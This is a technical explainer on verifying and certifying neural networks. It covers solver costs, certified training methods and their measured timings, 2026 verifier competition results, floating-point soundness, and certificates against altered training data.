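*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states that for some networks every complete verifier needs time exponential in the number of ReLUs. Most researchers expect this to be true, but it must rest on an unproved assumption, because an unconditional proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question.

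Practical searches are usually far shorter, partly because most patterns cannot occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units, each unit switches along a straight line in the plane. Fifty lines divide the plane into at most $1+50+1{,}225=1{,}276$ regions, so at most 1,276 of the $10^{15}$ patterns are possible. Bounds also shorten the search, since a bound that settles a subproblem after ten splits removes the need to check up to $2^{40}$ patterns individually.

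Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, measured how search time grows with the number of unstable ReLUs. His networks imitate known functions, and a MILP solver running on eight processor cores looks for the input with the lowest output over the whole input range. This is the same kind of problem as finding an exact worst case. For a function with two inputs, the averages were:

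| Unstable ReLUs | Subproblems | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18,530 | 4 |
| 75 | 841,316 | 244 |
| 125 | over 2.3 million | over 1,800, unfinished |

Going from 50 to 75 unstable ReLUs multiplies the number of possible patterns by 33 million. The number of subproblems grew only 45-fold, but the running time still rose from four seconds to four minutes.

Verification time depends on more than the number of unstable ReLUs. The standard seven-layer network has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues report that after MTL-IBP training for changes of up to 2/255, at least 1.5% of them, or about 3,500, are unstable on an average image. Their verifier still proved 64% of the test images robust within 1,000 seconds each, because the allowed changes are small and the bounds settle most activation patterns early.

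### Measured training times

Mao and colleagues also timed the methods, with one GPU per run. The table gives hours of training, then hours of verification on the test images. They used an Nvidia L4 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for TinyImageNet, and an older RTX 2080 Ti for the rest, so times are comparable only within a row.

| Data and radius | PGD, training only | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
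|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 1.6 / 0.5 | 5.0 / 1.7 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.7 / 8.9 | 1.5 / 7.2 | 2.7 / 14.4 | 1.5 / 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.8 | 3.3 / 36 | 7.5 / 53 | 6.7 / 44 | 10.0 / 75 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 17.8 | 3.1 / 5.3 | 5.8 / 5.6 | 11.4 / 18.1 | 6.1 / 15.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.8 | 18.6 / 1.4 | 55.6 / 3.6 | 30.6 / 5.0 | 41.7 / 1.4 |

IBP trained faster than PGD in every row because the PGD attacks used three restarts of up to ten steps each. People often describe certified training as the slower option, and it can be when the attack needs less computation. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports 77 minutes for IBP on a small four-layer CIFAR-10 network, and far less for its own method, which uses only adversarial training.

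The cost model predicts that CROWN-IBP takes twice as long as IBP, and the measured ratio was between 1.9 and 3.0. The model overestimates the training time for attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it predicts that PGD training takes 12.5 times as long as IBP, but the measured ratio was 2.3.

*Ignition Phase* (2025) compares PGD with ordinary training for a ResNet-50 on an RTX 4090D. An epoch took 19 seconds with ordinary training and 124 seconds with a 20-step attack, which is 6.4 times as long, while the model predicts 21 times. Each attack step therefore took about 27% as long as an ordinary training step. One likely reason is that an attack needs the gradient for the input but not for the weights. Timing a few steps of each method is safer than relying on the multiples.

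Software can affect training time as much as the method does. De Palma and colleagues rewrote COLT, an earlier method that trains a network layer by layer, in a different programming framework. On the same GPU, this cut its training time for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 48 hours to 8.5. Their own method, IBP-R, took 2.6 hours.

Tuning multiplies all these figures. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 settings, which would take 3,000 GPU-hours at ten hours per run, the time MTL-IBP takes on CIFAR-10. They found that trying fewer settings harmed the results considerably more than giving the verifier less time.

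### Fewer and shorter solver calls

Training needs the solver only for examples that neither an attack nor a fast bound can decide. If an attack has already broken an example, training can use the input it found, though that input may not be the worst one. If a fast bound certifies the example, there is no violation to repair. The share of undecided examples depends on the training method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the results of Mao and colleagues imply that about 1.5% of the test images are undecided for a network trained with IBP, 21% for SABR and 44% for MTL-IBP. If the same shares held throughout training, the 58 days of one-second calls would shrink to 21 hours, 12 days and 26 days. The true savings would be smaller because undecided examples are usually the slowest to solve.

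Selecting difficult examples by another measure also saves time, but a wrong guess can leave a violation in an example the solver never checks. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tested selection with attacks, using 20% of the examples. Training time fell from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 230 to 114 minutes on TinyImageNet. Robust accuracy was higher than with attacks on every example. The same approach seems worth trying with a solver, as long as a verifier checks the finished network on all examples.

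Calling the solver in only one epoch out of ten cuts solver time by 90%, but each proof stops applying once the weights change. Most of the skipped calls should come early in training, when the weights change fastest and a worst-case input soon becomes outdated. *Ignition Phase* applies the same idea to training with attacks instead of a solver. Replacing the first 10 to 30 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones saved 8% to 25% of the training time.

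Training can reuse stored counterexamples between solver calls, since testing one takes a single forward pass. If none of them still breaks the requirement, only a new search can show whether other violations exist.

A time limit caps $S$, and a stopped solver still supplies an input and a proven bound. Shortening the limit often changes the results little. In the final verification of their CIFAR-10 networks, Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and still identified the same best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. Verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, and from 1,585 to 227 hours for the SABR networks. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, although they describe the saving as more than an order of magnitude. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

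A solver that chooses the weights of only one layer, as in GDSolver, has a smaller problem to solve but cannot repair faults in the other layers.

Shorter attacks also save training time. For MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues found that one attack step was enough in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and that more steps reduced certified accuracy. This helps explain why MTL-IBP trained almost twice as fast as SABR on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

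### Training for fewer unstable ReLUs

All these measures reduce the number or length of solver calls for a given network. Training can also make the network itself easier to solve by adding a penalty for unstable ReLUs. Suppose interval limits place a unit's input between $L$ and $U$. Three penalties, each summed or averaged over the units, are

$$U-L,\qquad \min\bigl(\max(0,-L),\,\max(0,U)\bigr),\qquad \tfrac12\max(0,-L)\max(0,U).$$

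The first penalty is the width of the range. The second measures how far the unit is from being stable, and the third is the area of its triangle relaxation. For a unit with $L=-1$ and $U=4$, the penalties equal 5, 1 and 2. Raising $L$ to zero would make the unit stable and reduce the second and third penalties to zero, but the first would still be 4.

De Palma and colleagues use the triangle area as a penalty in IBP-R. In one version, they switch the penalty off for any example on which the attack succeeds, since there is no robustness to prove. This raised natural accuracy at 8/255 from 51.4% to 52.7% but brought no benefit at 2/255.

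Tsay tested the first two penalties. Each adds one interval pass per step, which made training take 1.4 to 3 times as long. The next table shows how the width penalty affected his networks with five hidden layers of 25 units. Solving times are for the same function as before, and the last two columns are averages over three functions, relative to training without a penalty.

| Penalty weight | Unstable ReLUs | Solving time (seconds) | Test error | Training time |
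|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | over 1,800 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 79 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 2.45 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0.23 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 0.03 | 11.0 | 1.76 |

The lightest penalty reduced the solving time at least a thousandfold, and the test error also fell. The heaviest penalty made the problem trivial to solve but multiplied the test error by 11. Since ordinary training took less than two minutes, the first solver run saved at least as much time as the lightest penalty added to training.

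An older penalty, $-\tanh(1+LU)$, left at least 122 of the 125 units unstable on this function. Tsay suspects that its gradient is too weak. For $L=-10$ and $U=10$, for example, the hyperbolic tangent is almost flat, so the penalty barely changes the unit during training.

Tsay's third penalty directly measures how loose the relaxation is. For a training input, a linear program finds the lowest output that the relaxed network allows, and the penalty is the gap between that and the true output. The linear program's solution also gives the gradient, so no further solving is needed. Used alone with the lightest weight, this penalty left all 125 units unstable, and the solver still took 582 seconds.

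Combining it with the width penalty cut the solving time to 0.6 seconds, but training took ten times as long as without penalties. Compared with the width penalty alone, the combination adds roughly 840 seconds of training and saves 1.1 seconds per solver call, so it saves time overall only after about 750 calls. On a harder function, it cut the solving time from 470 to 2.5 seconds and would save time overall after two calls.

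### Moving work from training to verification

The choice of training method also affects how long verification takes. IBP constrains the network so strongly that on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 a fast bound certifies 54.6% of the test images, nearly all of the 56.0% that a complete verifier can certify. For MTL-IBP, the fast bound certifies only 23.3% and the complete verifier 64.4%. MTL-IBP's additional 8.4 points of certified accuracy therefore take 39 more hours of verification, and almost seven more hours of training.

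This tradeoff makes sense if the network needs verification only once, but not if the weights change every week, because each update requires a new proof. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of relying on ever longer time limits.

On TinyImageNet, training takes most of the time. With MTL-IBP, training took 42 hours and verification took 1.4 hours. Verification was short partly because the network misclassifies 64% of the images, and these don't need to be verified.

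### Choosing between a solver, a bound and an attack

Before choosing, it helps to train a small trial network, run the solver on perhaps 50 random examples and put the average time into the formula. Any run that times out should count as the full time limit.

- **An exact solver** suits a network with up to about 100 unstable ReLUs and a requirement that covers one input region or a few hundred examples. A thousand updates with one four-second call each take little more than an hour. With tens of thousands of examples, the solver is practical only if calls take well under a second or if most examples never reach it.
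- **A provable bound** suits larger networks and larger data sets when a missed violation could do serious harm. IBP is the cheapest choice and leaves the least work for the verifier. SABR and MTL-IBP are better for small allowed changes if there is time for a long verification.
- **An attack** is enough when a missed violation would be cheap to correct. It costs less accuracy than a bound, but the finished network will usually have no useful certificate.

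If missing a violation would be serious but training with either a solver or a bound would take too long, it is better to use a smaller network or a narrower requirement than to rely on an attack.

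## Checking the finished network

The final check comes after all training, rounding and compression, and it has five steps:

1. Freeze the network in the form that people will use, including its number format and any processing of the inputs.
2. Write down the property: which inputs the check covers, which changes it allows, and what the output must satisfy.
3. Run the network on the unaltered inputs, then attack the ones it classifies correctly.
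4. Run a complete verifier on every input that survives the attack, with the same time limit for each.
5. Count every input that the verifier cannot settle in time as uncertified.

The attack comes first because it takes little compute and finds most of the failures. The 2026 verifier competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then tries fast bounds without splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

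Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 test inputs and proves 700 of them robust. Another 200 fail, either because the network misclassifies them or because someone found a harmful change. The last 100 time out. The certified accuracy is 70%, and the true share of robust inputs is between 70% and 80%. A report should give both bounds, along with the time limit and the hardware.

Leaving out the undecided inputs and reporting 700 out of 900, or 78%, would be wrong, because the undecided inputs are the hardest cases and there is no reason to expect them to be robust as often as the others. A property that covers the whole input space, such as global individual fairness, remains unproved if even one region is undecided.

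### Certified networks in the 2026 competition

Timeouts are now a serious obstacle even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, checked six networks trained with MTL-IBP on 10,000 test images each. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. The table's last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy to give the highest possible share of robust images. All figures are percentages.

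| Data and radius | Network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 35.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 | 30.2 |
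| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 | 32.4 |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it may still be the more robust of the two, because the ranges of possible robust accuracy for the two networks overlap.

Kaulen proposed a competition benchmark based on these networks, arguing that better training has little practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time. For each network, he drew two images that had taken α,β-CROWN up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three on which it had timed out. The resulting 60 cases had an average time limit of six minutes in the competition.

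| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |

No other tool proved any of the cases. SuperSimple's basic attack found as many counterexamples as the best tools did, so they differ in what they proved.

These success rates are much lower than they would be on ordinary test images, because cases that had timed out make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original checks. The selection may also favour α,β-CROWN, because α,β-CROWN had already solved 42 of the 60 cases when it had more time.

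### Wrong answers from verifiers

A reported proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug or uses an unsound method. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the main track, counting invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. SobolBox reports a property as proved if its sampling and local searches find no violation, which its developer acknowledges is not a sound proof.

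False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, so the competition includes problems with known answers. One benchmark turns logic formulas into networks, so the correct verdict follows from the formula. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed to evade standard attacks. On its 60 cases, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave no wrong answers on SoundnessBench or elsewhere in the main track and came second overall.

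On other benchmarks, a false proof can easily escape notice. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT lost no points, but the benchmark's creators had already removed most cases that a strong attack could break, so other tools had little chance of exposing an error. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may be correct, but the competition results don't confirm that.

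The practical safeguard is to repeat at least some of the proofs with a second verifier that shares no code with the first. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Rounding errors

Even a correct proof can fail on real hardware. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. Consider

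$$f(x)=\max(0,\,x+2048)-2048,\qquad 0.5\le x\le1,$$

with the requirement that the output stay above 0.4. In exact arithmetic $f(x)=x$, so the output is at least 0.5 and the requirement holds. But 16-bit half precision keeps only 11 significant binary digits, so from 2,048 to 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. The sum $x+2048$ therefore rounds to 2,048 for every allowed input, and the output is always 0. Every allowed input is a counterexample on that hardware.

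In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error near 2,048 is at most about 0.00012, far too small to violate the requirement. The same failure would require a constant of about 16.8 million. The order of operations also matters, because a program that combined 2,048 and −2,048 before adding $x$ would return the right answer even in 16-bit arithmetic.

One remedy is to prove a margin larger than the total rounding error. Here the margin is 0.1, which is enough at 32 bits. At 16 bits the error can reach 1, so the proof in exact arithmetic no longer applies. In a deep network, errors pass from layer to layer, and the bound has to account for all of them. The verifier's own calculations are also rounded, which can push a computed bound to the wrong side of the true value. PyRAT's developers, for instance, claim floating-point soundness on CPUs but not on GPUs.

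The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the requirements by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. Now the input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed software version. If the output must not exceed 1.2, a counterexample that produces 1.19995 still earns points for the tool that found it, because the output is within 0.0001 of a violation. But it no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference run also rounds, so the verdict on such borderline cases still depends on the software.

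### New inputs

Proofs around test images do not extend to the next image, but they can support a statistical estimate if the test images are a random sample and nobody used them to train the network or choose its settings. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of all such images that the same check would certify is at least

$$0.70-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2\times1000}}.$$

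For $\delta=0.05$ this is 66.1%. The estimate applies only to new images from the same source.

A verifier can also check a new input when it arrives and prove that no allowed change to the input would alter the network's decision. The decision may still be wrong, because the correct answer is not yet known.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use verification to study how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Their starting point is stability. If replacing any one training example hardly changes the network's loss on any input, the network cannot depend much on the particular examples it has seen, so its loss on new data should be close to its training loss. Let $\epsilon(S)$ be the largest change in loss that one replacement in the training set $S$ can cause. A verifier can bound this for the observed training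 set, but a guarantee about new data also has to consider the other training sets that might have been drawn. They therefore define

$$B_\beta(S)=\max_{S'}\;\epsilon(S')\,e^{-\beta d(S,S')},$$

where $d(S,S')$ counts the examples in which the two sets differ. Very different training sets count for less, and $\beta$ determines how quickly their influence fades. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

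$$\mathbb E\bigl[\text{loss on new data}-\text{training loss}\bigr]\;\le\;B_\beta(S)\,\exp\left(\beta\sqrt{\frac n2\log\frac1\delta}+\frac{n\beta^2}{8}\right).$$

For $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.05$, the exponential factor is about 3.9 whatever the size of the training set. If the verifier proves that $B_\beta(S)$ is at most 0.01, the expected gap is at most 0.039.

The theorem needs no separate test set and, unlike many earlier stability results, does not require a convex or smooth loss. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier sound ones. But the theorem bounds the average gap over possible training sets, so it does not directly bound the gap for a particular trained network, though they sketch a looser bound for that case. It also concerns average loss, so individual new inputs can still have a high loss. For a finished network with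 plenty of unused test data, the simple estimate above is more informative.

### Altered training data

A proof about frozen weights holds however the weights were produced. But someone who tampered with the training data may have changed how the network behaves on inputs the proof doesn't cover, for example by making it respond to a hidden trigger. A separate kind of certificate addresses this by proving that a decision would have been the same after any change to the training data within a specified limit.

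*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracking all the weights that altered training data could produce. The fastest version of the method keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight. At every training step, it bounds the gradient over all permitted data and all weights within the current limits, then updates the limits. If an attacker can alter only $n$ examples in a batch, the method adds up the $n$ largest shifts that individual examples could cause, separately for each weight. After training, a verifier checks whether every combination of weights within the final limits gives the same decision.

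These limits can become very loose. Take the network $f(x)=wx$ with one training example at $x=1$, whose label $y$ an attacker can set anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. With squared error, a step size of 0.25 and a starting weight of 0, each step is

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-0.5\,(w-y)=0.5w+0.5y.$$

After one step, $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. After two, it is really between 0.6 and 0.9, but interval limits give 0.5 to 1.0. The weight appears twice in the update, and the intervals treat the two appearances as independent. The error then grows with every step:

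| Training steps | True width of the range | Width with interval limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 22.7 |

Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data. Interval limits have the advantage of speed, and typically add less than twice the ordinary training time. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used the method for their stability bounds, and their tests included training a new final classifier on top of a large language model.

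*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids this growth by treating each training step exactly. A solver receives the permitted data, the current weight limits, the forward pass, the gradient and the update as one set of constraints, and finds the smallest and largest value of each new weight. In the example, this gives the true range at every step.

The method still loses information between steps. Suppose an attacker can alter only one of two examples, and each step uses a different one. The limits after the first step allow for a change to the first example, and the second step then also allows for a change to the second, even though the attacker can't change both.

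The solver handles two problems per weight at every step, which restricts MIBP-Cert to tiny networks. Lorenz and colleagues mostly used two layers of 20 units. On a synthetic data set with 100 training points, where each input value could change by up to 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 81.4% of test points, and an early version of Abstract Gradient Training certified 69.0%. For changes of up to 0.0001, the two were almost equal, at 83.3% and 83.8%, but MIBP-Cert took 19 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 0.04 seconds for Abstract Gradient Training. Increasing the width from 20 to 30 units made one MIBP-Cert pass take almost six times as long.

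MIBP-Cert can also model realistic errors in data. Lorenz and colleagues trained a network on a health survey of 714 older adults and assumed that respondents might have overstated their mental health by one level. They proved that 91.5% of the test predictions would stay the same. The other 8.5% are undecided, because the method allows for some weights that no altered data could produce. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that these predictions can change, but their result doesn't show this.

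An exact answer requires putting the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test into a single problem. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) does this for models with one linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. The problem is quadratic instead of linear because unknown weights multiply other unknowns. Any solution is a real attack, and the solver's bound is a valid certificate even if the solver stops early. With 100 training points, the solver proved within an hour which attack was worst when the attacker could flip up to five labels. With six or more flips, it ran out of time and gave only a bound. The faster methods certified no test points in any of these experiments.

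All three methods assume that the attacker cannot change the starting weights, the order of the examples or the training settings. Each certificate therefore covers only one training run with one random seed. For a network of ordinary size, controlling who can edit the data remains the main protection.

### Questions to ask about another team's certificate

- Are the certified weights, number format and input processing the same as those in use?
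- Which inputs and which changes does the proof cover?
- How many inputs did the team prove, break and leave undecided, and what was the time limit?
- Did anyone use the test inputs to choose training settings?
- Is the smallest proven margin larger than the possible rounding error?
- Has a second, independent verifier confirmed any of the proofs?
- How accurate is the network on ordinary inputs, and would a constant network also pass?
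- Who could have altered the training data?
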